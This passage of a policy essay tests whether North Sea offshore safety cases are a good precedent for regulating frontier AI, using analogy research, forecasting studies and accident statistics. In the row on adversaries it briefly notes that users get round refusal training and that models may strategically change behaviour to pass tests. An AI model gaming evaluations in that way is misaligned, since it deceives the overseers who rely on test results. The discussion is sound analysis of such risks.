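- Presumed: that a new strain which spreads between people is always followed by a pandemic.

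The three likenesses to 1918 would have been a related virus, spread from person to person, and risk to young adults. The differences would have included antibiotics, the mildness of the virus in the 1920s, and six weeks in which the new virus had not appeared outside the base. These differences bear mainly on how likely a pandemic was and how many people it would kill, and therefore on how much risk from a vaccine was worth accepting. Manufacturers could also now make a vaccine before the next flu season, a difference that was a reason to act.

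One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, kept asking when the government should stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He wanted the point defined by both the preparations and the progress of the disease, but nobody gave him an answer. Neustadt and May generalised "Alexander's question" and made it part of their method, asking what new evidence would change a presumption. Sencer's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. A vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity, and air travel could spread the virus across the country sooner. But Sencer combined making the vaccine and using it into one "go or no go" decision, which left no natural point to reconsider.

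The decision was not necessarily wrong just because no pandemic came, since even a 5% chance of a very deadly epidemic could justify buying vaccine for everyone. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote with hindsight, but their best evidence comes from before the outcome: the odds that nobody stated, the generalisation that Sencer listed as a fact, and the question that nobody answered.

Alexander's question, put to a government that wants AI safety cases because of their use in the North Sea, is what would persuade it that the safety cases were not working. One answer might be that outside testers regularly find serious dangers in models whose safety cases a reviewer has already accepted. If the government gives its answer in advance, it will find it harder to explain away such findings.

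### Why the comparison has to be on paper

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, ran three small experiments on whether irrelevant reminders of something familiar affect people's judgement. In the first two, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented college players. Players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position got higher ratings. In the third, 42 political science students recommended a response to an invented international crisis. Gilovich varied details that had no bearing on the right policy but would remind readers of either the Second World War or Vietnam, such as whether refugees fled in boxcars or in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention.

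These experiments show that an irrelevant resemblance can shift a judgement, even among people who assess players for a living. They involved 74 participants and no real consequences, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is when officials have weeks to decide and colleagues to argue with. Gilovich also did not test whether writing a list removes the effect. A list may help because a writer who has to enter "the refugees travelled by train" in a column of likenesses will probably see that it is irrelevant. Papers on AI safety can unintentionally contain similar cues. Terms such as "operator", "licence" and "safety-critical" make an AI company sound like a nuclear plant before anyone has compared the two.

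In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to examine how American leaders decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Leaders often cite history to sell a policy they have already chosen, so he had to show that analogies shaped their thinking as well as their speeches. He concludes that three analogies can account for their choices: the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) quotes a note that President Johnson scribbled to himself: "To give in = another Munich." The note is better evidence of Johnson's reasoning than a speech would be, because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

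Khong thinks a leader can use an analogy like this to judge how much is at stake, whether acting is morally right, what to do and how likely that is to succeed. He also points out that the usual lesson of Munich depends on the claim that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler, which nobody can check. A claim that safety cases prevented disasters has a similar problem, since nobody can check what would have happened without them.

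Khong's research doesn't establish that America would have stayed out of Vietnam if nobody had mentioned Munich. Johnson had other reasons to fight, and people drew different lessons from the same precedent. Johnson thought Korea showed the need for firmness, while George Ball, a senior official who opposed the war, thought it showed that America shouldn't fight a long, limited war. Khong also says that analogies have generally misled policymakers, who would do better to reason from the facts of the case, stated principles and international law. That seems too strong as advice. As Donato notes, a comparison with Pearl Harbor helped turn President Kennedy against a surprise air strike during the Cuban missile crisis, and his advisers examined and dropped less useful parallels.

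Listing likenesses and differences does not guarantee an honest comparison. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Johnson a long memorandum on whether France's war in Vietnam was a useful analogy. Bundy found almost no likenesses and many differences. For instance, France had fought to keep a colony, while America was supporting an independent country. The French public had also turned against its war, while Johnson had just won an election by a landslide. The memorandum would easily have passed May's test for differences, but Bundy compared America at the start of its war with France at the end of its own. As The New York Review of Books points out, he could have looked at France in 1950 or 1951, or asked what American opinion might be like by 1968.

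### Which differences matter

Bundy's list lacked a test of relevance. A difference weakens a precedent only if it removes something that made the remedy work in the source case. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a similar condition for scientific analogies in the 1960s, that the known differences must not include the properties that cause the effect. Bundy's remedy was military force, which had failed in the precedent, so the test is whether a difference removed a cause of France's failure. If France lost because its public grew tired of a long and costly war, Johnson's popularity in 1965 was not a relevant difference, because such a war could erode it too.

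The test also applies to similarities, which matter only if they help explain how a remedy works. Offshore oil and frontier AI both involve rich companies and public alarm, but neither fact explains how a safety case would prevent an explosion. A remedy can also work because something is absent, such as people trying to defeat it.

The comparer therefore has to say how the remedy worked before listing anything, or it is too easy to pick an explanation that suits the differences already found. For offshore safety cases this explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody has isolated their effect on accidents. Wilkinson's description of the work and Cullen's recommendations suggest a chain of four steps:

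1. People who know the platform find the ways in which a major accident could happen.
2. They work out whether the existing safeguards would stop each one, and fix the gaps.
3. A regulator who understands the argument challenges it, and can stop the platform from operating.
4. The platform stays close to its description, and inspectors and auditors check that it does.

Someone who credits a different cause, such as the change of regulator that Carson had called for, will need a different comparison.

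### Offshore platforms and frontier AI

The table below applies the four steps to eight features. Its AI entries draw mainly on Buhl and colleagues and on Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they describe themselves as outsiders to AI research.

| Feature | Offshore platforms | Frontier AI | Effect on the inference |
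|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Mostly familiar: fire, explosion, loss of well control, structural failure | Some identified, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but open-ended use makes a full list impossible | Hurts: people cannot assess dangers they have not found |
| Stable design | Much the same structure for decades, with changes that the operator can record | Developers retrain models and add tools after release | Hurts: the argument goes out of date |
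| Operating history | Over 25 years in British waters by 1992, plus experience abroad | Months for a new model, and older models are an uncertain guide | Hurts claims about rare accidents, but barely affects the search for gaps |
| Bounded site | One location and a known maximum number of people on board | Many users, products and countries at once | Hurts, unless the safety case covers one specific use |
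| Regulator's expertise | Specialist inspectors, though Cullen found too few of them before 1988 | Concentrated in the companies, with some in government institutes | Helps the case for developers doing the writing, and hurts outside review |
| Number of operators | 215 safety cases in the first round | A handful of developers | Helps: reviewers can spend longer on each |
| Intelligent adversaries | Rare, and not the main concern | Users who try to defeat safeguards, and possibly the models themselves | Hurts: the danger can adapt to the safeguard |
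| Speed of change | Years to design and build | New leading models several times a year | Hurts, but hurts fixed rules as well |

The steps depend on one another, so counting the verdicts would be a mistake. For example, even if there are few developers to review and each review is done perfectly, the reviews protect nobody if they cover the wrong hazards.

The row on adversaries is probably the most damaging to the analogy. Escaping gas does not learn where the detectors are, and an engineer who shows that a fire wall will hold for about two hours can expect it to do so whether or not anyone has read the safety case. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues reported that users had found it easy to get round the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They also cited research suggesting that models may change their behaviour strategically to pass a test. If a model does that, good results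 could mean either that it is safe or that it has recognised the test.

But safety engineering has dealt with adversaries elsewhere. Engineers of critical systems define a "design basis", the worst events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can extend this idea to "design basis threats", which describe attackers and what they might do, but warn that it may be hard to list enough such events for AI. So an older industry may already have a way to handle adversaries, but a writer who borrows it is relying on a security precedent and should compare that precedent with AI separately.

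The rows on hazards and site both weaken the analogy because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it or what other safeguards they will put around it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the engineering of a system such as an autopilot in eight steps, starting with its environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people who will use it, who are usually trained. Engineers can ask what could go wrong only after they know these things. With a general-purpose model, the companies that build products on it therefore have to do much of this work. American regulators apply the same logic when they certify aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because whether software is safe depends on the aircraft it helps to fly.

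A frontier model is in this respect more like a component than an oil platform. The offshore precedent fits a hospital's diagnostic system or a bank's automated agent better than it fits the model underneath. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that safety cases may have to narrow to particular applications if assurance gets harder. Developers have a commercial reason to resist this, because a model they can release for any purpose is worth more. A narrow safety case also doesn't cover theft of the model, or dangers that may arise while the developer is still testing it, before it has any application.

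Some differences can be fixed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "guards", separate and simpler components that monitor the main system as it runs. Operators of a nuclear reactor keep it within safe limits by measuring a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without following everything in the core. If an AI developer could define safe limits as clearly, the second step would depend less on understanding the model. Such limits are easier to define for an AI that controls a chemical plant, where they are physical, than for one that answers questions about chemistry. For differences that can be fixed, the list is most useful for identifying what to build before relying on the precedent.

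Buhl and colleagues have a more direct answer to the rows that weaken the analogy. They argue that if nobody can write an adequate safety case for an advanced system, nobody should deploy it. The difficulty of writing one is then a reason to hold back the model, not to drop the requirement. This is a good argument, but it makes the safety case a condition for deployment, whereas the four steps describe a way of finding and fixing dangers. The North Sea would be a precedent for such a condition only if the regulator had kept platforms shut because their operators could not show that they were safe. The condition also works only if the reviewer can recognise an inadequate safety case, which brings back the problem of expertise.

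### The conditions that Buhl and colleagues list

Buhl and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind in their table of conditions under which safety cases are preferable to specific rules. There are six:

- Experts cannot say which precise actions will make the system safe enough.
- Rules are slow to change once they are in place.
- Developers know much more than regulators.
- The activity is very risky.
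- The requirement covers few developers.
- Those developers can afford the cost.

They think most of these are likely to hold for frontier AI. But they call the level of risk only "possible" because experts disagree, and say it is unclear whether the number of developers will stay small.

The table gives reasons as well as likenesses. For instance, if rules go out of date quickly, a regulator that writes them may lock in poor practice. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues also name two conditions that favour neither rules nor safety cases. The first is the regulator's capacity, since rules take more of it to write and safety cases take more to enforce. The second is companies' desire to get round the regulator's aims, since it is unclear whether they would find it easier to exploit loopholes in rules or a reviewer's subjective judgement.

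Their question, however, is whether safety cases suit AI better than rules do, while someone who cites the North Sea needs to know whether safety cases would work for AI as they did there. Rapid change, for example, makes safety cases look better than rules, because a regulator can't rewrite its rules every few months, but it also makes safety cases work less well than they did offshore. If both methods did badly and safety cases did slightly less badly, that would be a reason to prefer safety cases, but not to expect the protection that an oil platform gets.

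The table also has no column for an older industry. Buhl and colleagues draw the conditions from general writing on safety cases and on regulation by broad principles, so a reader cannot see whether offshore oil met them. Offshore oil probably met some only partly. Regulators had long written specific rules for platforms, though Cullen thought many of those rules were poor.

Buhl and colleagues' six conditions omit four rows of the offshore comparison: operating history, the bounded site, adversaries, and whether the design stays the same after approval. They know about most of these problems and discuss several elsewhere in the paper, including open-ended use and safeguards that fail. But they conclude that conditions in the industry "favor the use of safety cases" immediately after the table, and most of the rows it omits weaken the analogy between offshore and AI.

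Two of the conditions also count both for and against safety cases. High risk makes the expense of a safety case easier to justify, but it also makes false reassurance more dangerous. Developers know more about their systems than outsiders do, which is a reason to have them write the safety case but also a reason to doubt that anyone outside can check it. Offshore, the crew partly remedied that imbalance, because they knew the platform and were not its managers. An AI company's researchers might play that role if they could speak freely, although they do not face the danger in the way a platform's crew did.

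Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases for the newest systems, learn which practices work, and turn those into precise rules for later systems of similar capability, repeating the process as the frontier advances. Industries have usually moved from rules to safety cases, and this proposal reverses that order for each generation of models. It also suits the comparison, since the differences in the rows on hazards, history and expertise are less of a problem for a kind of system that people have used for several years.

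### What airliners have that other technologies lack

Civil aviation has such a safe operating history that people readily treat its methods as proven. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that the industry's visible methods are not what makes airliners reliable.

Downer's argument begins with a problem of measurement. Regulators expect the most serious failures of an airliner's critical systems to be extremely rare, on the order of one in a billion flying hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to fly that long. Tests before certification cover a tiny fraction of that time, and they can't reproduce everything that will happen in service. Calculations rest on assumptions about how parts fail and how well tests represent real use, and those assumptions can be wrong in ways nobody has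 yet noticed. Downer calls an accident "rational" when it results from a belief that was reasonable on the evidence but false. One of his examples is the Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988, after metal fatigue had developed in a way engineers had not properly understood.

Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as calculated. According to Downer, this is because manufacturers learn from an enormous amount of flying and change their designs very slowly. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year completes a billion hours in about 33 years. Investigators study the failures, engineers correct the causes, and the next aircraft is similar enough to the last for the lessons to apply. Both conditions are necessary, and even billions of hours on one design would teach engineers little about a radically different one.

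Other dangerous technologies use similar assessments without this background. Downer mainly contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are few and varied in design and whose worst accidents are too terrible to serve as lessons. In his account, a formal assessment of a reactor may look like one for an airliner but deserve much less trust. A writer on AI therefore cannot cite the safety of flying as evidence that the documents aviation engineers produce, including any safety cases, can be trusted.

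Bloomfield and Rushby give the engineers' methods more credit. They say no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements, even though the verification methods are fairly elementary. They trace all the failures to earlier stages, where engineers decide what the requirements should be. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt properly with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. If this is right, careful verification achieves a great deal even for new software. But Bloomfield and Rushby also say the whole approach relies on extensive experience and data. A mistaken requirement is also often the kind of unnoticed assumption that worries Downer, so their evidence limits his argument more than it refutes it.

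Offshore oil falls between airliners and reactors. There were too few platforms to show that disasters were extremely rare, but small leaks and fires happened often enough for operators to learn from them.

Unlike a new reactor, a popular AI model quickly builds up service experience, because it handles so many requests that its developer can collect a huge record of use within weeks. That record is good evidence about frequent faults, including many of the ways users get round safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about the next model, because AI designs change faster than airliner designs, and it provides hardly any evidence about catastrophes that have not yet happened. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit of acceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No operating record could confirm a figure that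 low. A developer would have to derive it from an understanding of how the model works, and Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2025 that engineers did not yet understand models in enough detail to do so.

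## Checking base rates across safety case regimes

Even a careful comparison of offshore oil with AI relies on a single source case. A government that requires safety cases for AI is predicting that they will prevent accidents, and one industry's history is a poor guide to how often such predictions come true. Psychologists call reasoning from the details of the case at hand the inside view. Taking the outside view means finding a set of similar past cases and counting how they turned out.

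*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He was working with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the education ministry. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience of such projects how similar teams had fared. The man said that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. The experienced member had known how similar teams fared when he gave his own estimate, but apparently hadn't used that knowledge.

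To take the outside view of safety cases, a researcher first writes down what qualifies an example for the reference class, and only then looks up the results. Otherwise, the researcher can find a reason to drop an inconvenient example, such as the Nimrod or the railways. The search has to cover failures, abandoned attempts and refusals as well as adoptions, and the researcher starts counting only after it is finished.

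### Experiments on forecasting from past cases

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether experts predict better if they list and score past cases first. They wrote short descriptions of eight real disputes, including a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover in telecoms and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. For each dispute, experts on conflict or forecasting chose the likely outcome from a list of three to six options.

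Some experts gave a prediction. Others described as many similar disputes as they could, noted similarities and differences, rated each dispute's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-scoring analogy as the forecast, so the expert did not make the final judgement.

Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time, unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and experts using the structured method were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 56% among experts who thought of at least two analogies, and 60% among those who also had direct experience of the closest one, though only 23 forecasts met both conditions.

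The results are encouraging, but the study was small. The researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted 44 forecasts as unaided because the experts had looked for analogies and found none. The structured method also did worse than unaided judgement on the nurses' dispute. A forecast that picks the outcome of a dispute from a list is also easier to score than an estimate of what a regulation will do over thirty years.

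In a side test, Green and Armstrong used the outcome that most of the analogies pointed to, and accuracy fell from 46% to 40%. A class padded with poor matches can therefore be worse than one good match. Another side test looked at 22 forecasts in which experts contradicted their own analogies. The experts were right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time, which favours fixing the counting rule in advance.

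Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests in business. In the first, on private-equity investment decisions, a reference class did better than a few analogies that the decision-maker already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same test. Investors at a private-equity firm forecast the return on a current deal by tracing it step by step, and their median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the closest ones. According to Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, Lovallo had expected professionals to do well on deals they had researched exhaustively. McKinsey Quarterly's figures show that the investors were more hopeful than past returns justified, though they could still have been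 right about this deal.

The second test, described in *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013), was on film revenues. Ordinary filmgoers read brief summaries of 19 films and judged how similar each was to older ones. The forecast for each film was the average revenue of the older films, weighted by similarity. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard statistical methods.

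Film studios have hundreds of past releases to compare a new film with, and they know what each one earned. Safety case regimes are few, and governments have measured them in different ways or not at all, so we shouldn't expect the outside view to improve accuracy as much. But it corrects the same habit of relying on too few comparisons. The head of a major studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he usually compared a new film with one other, or at most two, and a writer who cites only the North Sea is relying on a single case in the same way.

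A single precedent can also be too recent to judge. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine. Its officials relied only on Milford Haven, a Welsh oil port, as the most comparable site. Critics observed in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the tanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

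### Six attempts to introduce safety cases

For the AI question, the class could contain every sector in which, after Piper Alpha, an official inquiry or public body proposed safety cases for organisations not yet required to write them. Sectors would qualify regardless of whether the proposal was adopted or what resulted, so the class includes cases where it was refused. The six entries below qualify, as would others such as Australia's offshore industry, where Wilkinson worked as a regulator.

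| Sector | Adopted? | Outcome measured | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore oil and gas | Yes, 1992 | Leaks, injuries and deaths | Fair: long records, but several reforms at once and no comparison group |
| UK rail | Yes, 1994, then replaced in 2006 | Deaths in train crashes | Weak: new braking equipment arrived in the same years |
| UK defence | Yes, and kept after the Nimrod loss of 2006 | One inquiry's findings about one aircraft | Strong on how a safety case failed, weak on accident rates |
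| English healthcare | Partly: for health software, not for hospitals as a whole | Mainly the experience of staff who tried it | Weak: opinion |
| English high-rise housing | Yes, under a 2022 Act | Whether documents pass assessment | Too early to judge deaths |
| US offshore oil and gas | No, after Deepwater Horizon in 2010 | Later disasters | Weak: short record, other reforms |

The two offshore entries are the most useful pair to compare. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people, a presidential commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. The Interior Department had already ordered offshore companies to run safety management systems, but it did not then require them to get a safety case accepted. American waters went the next ten years without another disaster on that scale. Ten years is far too short to prove anything, but quiet periods also happen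 without safety cases.

Even this small comparison depends on what counts as an offshore disaster. In 2021 the Seacor Power, a vessel that serviced oil platforms, capsized off Louisiana, and 13 people died. It counts only if the definition includes service vessels as well as rigs and platforms.

The timing of Britain's rail accidents is evidence against crediting safety cases with better safety. The fatal crashes at Southall, Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Potters Bar, between 1997 and 2002, all happened while the safety case regulations were in force. The best period came after the regulations were dropped, when no passenger died in a train crash in Britain between February 2007 and August 2020. The improvement is far more likely to have come from equipment that automatically brakes a train if it passes a red signal, which the industry had fitted to much of the network by the end of 2003,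 than from dropping the regulations. Anyone who accepts that explanation for the railways should be equally willing to consider whether new equipment explains a good safety record offshore.

High-rise housing has the newest safety case regime in this comparison. The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in 2017. Since January 2024, the people responsible for occupied residential buildings in England at least 18 metres or seven storeys high have had to prepare safety cases, and the regulator began calling buildings in for assessment that April. We can learn from assessments in 2025 and 2026 how many buildings have adequate documents. But fires that kill dozens of people are so rare that death counts won't help us judge whether the regime works for decades.

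The success rate of safety cases in the table depends on how success is defined. If it means adoption, the class has three full adoptions, one partial adoption, one adoption that the government later reversed, and one refusal. If it means no further disaster after the change, British offshore oil passes, rail and defence fail, and American offshore oil passes without safety cases. If it means good evidence that safety cases themselves reduced deaths, none of the six qualifies.

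### What to count in the North Sea

The verdict can shift in the same way within a single industry. British offshore oil has the best records of the six, and much of the research on it concerns hydrocarbon releases (leaks of oil or gas). A leak started the Piper Alpha fire, and leaks are common enough to count every year.

In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp analysed releases from 1995 to 2011. They used regression to separate the change over time from the effects of each installation's type, age, location, water depth and other factors, and found that releases still fell significantly. Energy Voice reports the average drop as 3.2% a year, which compounds to about 40% over those 16 years.

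This is a measured outcome, which is better evidence than most safety methods have. But Acheampong and colleagues' data begin two years after most of the regulations took effect, so they include no earlier period for comparison, and every British platform came under the same regime. Energy Voice attributes the fall to the safety case regime, but the data show only that it happened during the regime. The researchers expected a steady decline if operators kept reducing risk as the law required, but better technology and the industry's growing experience could also produce one.

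The size of the fall also depends on the years chosen. Energy Voice says that releases halved from a peak of more than 300 in 1994 to just over 100 in 2011, though that is a drop of nearly two-thirds. The trade magazine Offshore reported a 48% reduction in three years, measured against a target the industry had set in 2010. A campaign that starts from a recent high will often look successful, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

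Severity matters more than either of these choices. Of the 4,294 releases that Energy Voice lists between 1992 and 2012, only 192, or about 4%, were "major", so the total can fall steeply even if major releases are as common as ever. As the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha approached, Howard Harte, who managed offshore operations at HSE, told Offshore Technology that minor releases had been falling but major ones were "not showing any discernible reduction". At about the same time, HSE warned operators that they had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

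Nine years earlier, Oil & Gas Journal's *UK North Sea safety at highest level in 18 years* had been more positive, reporting that major releases in 2008–09 were at their lowest since HSE became the regulator in 1991. Both statements can be true, since one low year doesn't make a trend. But a writer could quote either one accurately and still mislead a reader who saw only that one.

### Measuring deaths from the disaster year

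Death counts are easy to misuse, though they seem a more direct measure than leaks. In Hansard (1999), a minister gave Parliament the yearly number of deaths in Britain's oil and gas extraction industry, onshore and offshore, from 1986–87 onward. The figure for 1988–89 is 5, which, according to a footnote, excludes the 167 people who died on Piper Alpha.

Including the Piper Alpha deaths, the total for 1988–89 was 172. The following year it was 2. This 99% fall came before Lord Cullen had reported and three years before the safety case regulations existed. Any policy that a government introduces after a disaster will appear to save lives if the comparison starts with the disaster.

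The table below uses the official figures to compare different baselines with the average of 2.4 deaths a year for 1993–94 to 1997–98, the first five years in which the regulations applied. The 1997–98 figure was provisional.

| Baseline | Deaths a year | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 alone, with Piper Alpha | 172 | 99% |
| 1986–87 to 1992–93, with Piper Alpha | 31 | 92% |
| The same seven years, without Piper Alpha | 7.1 | 66% |
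| The same seven years, also without the 1992 Cormorant Alpha helicopter crash, which killed 11 | 5.6 | 57% |

Someone who reads that safety cases cut offshore deaths by 90% should ask which years the figure compares and whether they include 1988, the year of the Piper Alpha disaster. If the writer can't trace the figure to an official series, nobody should repeat it.

A fall of 57% or 66% would still be impressive. Serious injuries are numerous enough to vary less erratically, and they averaged 82 a year in the seven earlier years and 48 in the next three, a drop of about 40%. The reporting rules changed in 1996, so later figures are not comparable. This drop counts against the conclusion Woolfson and colleagues reached in 1996, that safety had improved little or not at all. They could reply that these are totals, not rates, and that an industry employing fewer people will have fewer injuries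 even if it is no safer.

The figures also don't separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else that happened after Piper Alpha. Oil & Gas Journal reported that by November 1991, a year before the government made the regulations, companies had checked the position of 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them. Companies altered platforms during Cullen's inquiry because they anticipated his recommendations. The shock of the disaster probably caused some of the improvement.

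Leaving Piper Alpha out of the baseline creates a different problem. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* finds that safety standards in the British North Sea are normally high and that major disasters have pushed up the death figures. Cullen designed the safety case mainly to prevent those disasters, but a comparison that excludes them mostly measures everyday accidents such as falls and crushed hands.

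### Thirty-four years without a disaster

No fire, explosion or collapse on a British offshore installation has killed ten or more people since 1992. Whether those 34 years are evidence of improvement depends on how often such disasters would have happened anyway. If they occur independently, at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *t* years is

P(0) = exp(−rt)

where exp(−rt) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −rt. Suppose that without any improvement Britain would have had one disaster every 20 years. Then *r* is 0.05, *t* is 34, and *rt* is 1.7, the number of disasters to expect. The chance of none at all is exp(−1.7), or 18%. So a regime that achieved nothing would have had nearly a one-in-five chance of a perfect record.

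The chance of a quiet run is 7% at a rate of one disaster every 13 years and 32% at one every 30 years. These rates are illustrations, not estimates, though the record gives a rough idea of the range. Sea Gem and Piper Alpha make two disasters in the 27 years from 1965 to 1992, or about one every 13 years. Excluding Sea Gem, an early drilling rig, as too different to count leaves one disaster in the same period. With so few events, this choice raises the chance of a quiet run from 7% to about 30%.

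The calculation can also be used to compare explanations. If the reforms halved the rate from one disaster every 20 years to one every 40, the chance of 34 quiet years would be 43%, which is 2.3 times the chance if the reforms did nothing. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the reforms worked at about 70%. That is a reasonable shift in opinion but far from proof. Even if the reforms had made disasters impossible, the ratio would be only 5.5, and it would be evidence for the reforms as a whole, not for safety cases in particular.

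Waiting for enough data to show an improvement would take decades. If disasters happened once every 20 years on average, a quiet run would have to last 60 years before the chance of seeing it without any improvement fell to 5%. The old regime had a quiet run of more than 22 years, from the collapse of Sea Gem to the Piper Alpha explosion, and the safety case regulations didn't match it until about 2015.

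The event record needs checking too, because the run depends on leaving out helicopter crashes. Crashes in 2002 and 2009 killed 11 and 16 people on flights serving British offshore fields. Oil & Gas Journal's report of record safety in 2008–09 also mentioned two years without a death offshore, but the reporting year ended on 31 March 2009 and the 2009 crash happened the next day. There are decent reasons to exclude it, since a platform's safety case can do little about a helicopter's gearbox, but offshore workers have to fly to their platforms, so the risk is part of their job. An analyst who includes helicopter crashes must also add the earlier ones to the baseline, including one in 1986 that killed 45 people.

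At the other extreme, the 2012 leak on the Elgin platform lasted more than 50 days and killed nobody. It does not appear in a count of deaths, although it was the kind of event that safety cases should prevent.

Finally, using a yearly rate assumes that the industry stayed the same size. Britain had hardly any offshore installations in 1965, so an average starting that year understates the danger to the larger industry of the 1990s. Suppose, for illustration, that there were on average one and a half times as many platforms after 1992 as in the baseline period. The expected number of disasters would rise from 1.7 to 2.55, and the chance of having none, even if safety had not improved, would fall from 18% to 8%. But the industry later shrank, with production falling after its 1999 peak, and fewer platforms mean fewer chances of a disaster. HSE's *Offshore statistics* lists data on the number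 of installations from 1992 to 2016, so a serious analysis could count platform-years instead of calendar years.

### Opinion and measured effects

Safety engineers have also looked for evidence that safety cases work. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (cited by Buhl and colleagues as 2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins judge that evidence to be poor. All three were working at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases began, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

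The most substantial study Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found was a 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill on what it means for assurance cases to "work". Assurance cases use the same kind of argument as safety cases but apply it more widely, for example to security. The report identified seven claims that people make for the method, including that it is more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocates responsibility better and offers an efficient route to certification. According to Habli and colleagues, the report's results rest entirely on a literature review and on what interviewees said about their own work, and the literature contained very little systematic measurement.

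The report is fair support for Buhl and colleagues' statement about practitioners' opinions, but it does not show that safety cases *are* effective. An earlier report by the same team, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), does not show this either, because its twelve examples of assurance cases from different fields document their use. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also reports opinions. Its nine interviewees generally found safety cases helpful for communicating safety arguments and managing safety issues.

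The British regulator, HSE, had a better opportunity than most to measure the effects of its regulations. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) drew on two studies by HSE and three by researchers at Aberdeen University. HSE concluded that the regulations were improving how the industry managed safety. Managers generally supported them, and workers said they felt more confident.

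When asked about cause, 9 of 21 companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. One company called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence", because it was already changing its management for other reasons. Managers mostly thought that better safety management would reduce accidents in the long run, but said they could not separate its effect from those of other causes. Some owners of drilling rigs doubted that rules written after a fire on a production platform were relevant to them.

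HSE also announced evidence of a "substantial reduction in risk". The evidence came from its analysis of risk figures in a limited number of the safety cases, in which operators had calculated how dangerous their own platforms were. The calculations may have been good, but they were predictions rather than measured outcomes, and the companies making them needed HSE to accept their safety cases.

Costs were easier to establish. HSE estimated that the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range it had forecast. In a later review, HSE (2020) recommended keeping the 2005 version of the regulations, and an annex to the UK government's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* regulations of 2015 checks how accurately officials had predicted the cost of the change. An official recommendation to keep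 a regulation may be sound, but it is a judgement and shouldn't be counted as a measured success.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that most safety activities have never had to pass this test, because their effects are so hard to measure. A regulator who rejected safety cases for lack of evidence might have to reject the alternatives too. They therefore don't conclude that safety cases are worthless, but want researchers to ask whether a safety case regime is better than a specific alternative, and where, when and how.

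They sketch one such study, of aircraft software. It would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the standard documents that software engineers already produce for certification. Researchers would first assess whether engineers better understood how software failures lead to danger, then count the safety incidents caused by software over five years. The authors suggest that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference to a conventional braking system, but a real difference to software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground. If so, the record of safety cases in familiar technology would understate their value for new technology such as AI. This is only a hypothesis, and the authors admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it.

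For AI developers, the intermediate measure is more practical. A government could ask some companies to write safety cases for a model and others to submit only their test results, then see which group had already found more of the serious faults that outside testers later discovered. This would take months instead of decades, but the experiment would be small because there are so few developers.

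### Choosing the class to suit the answer

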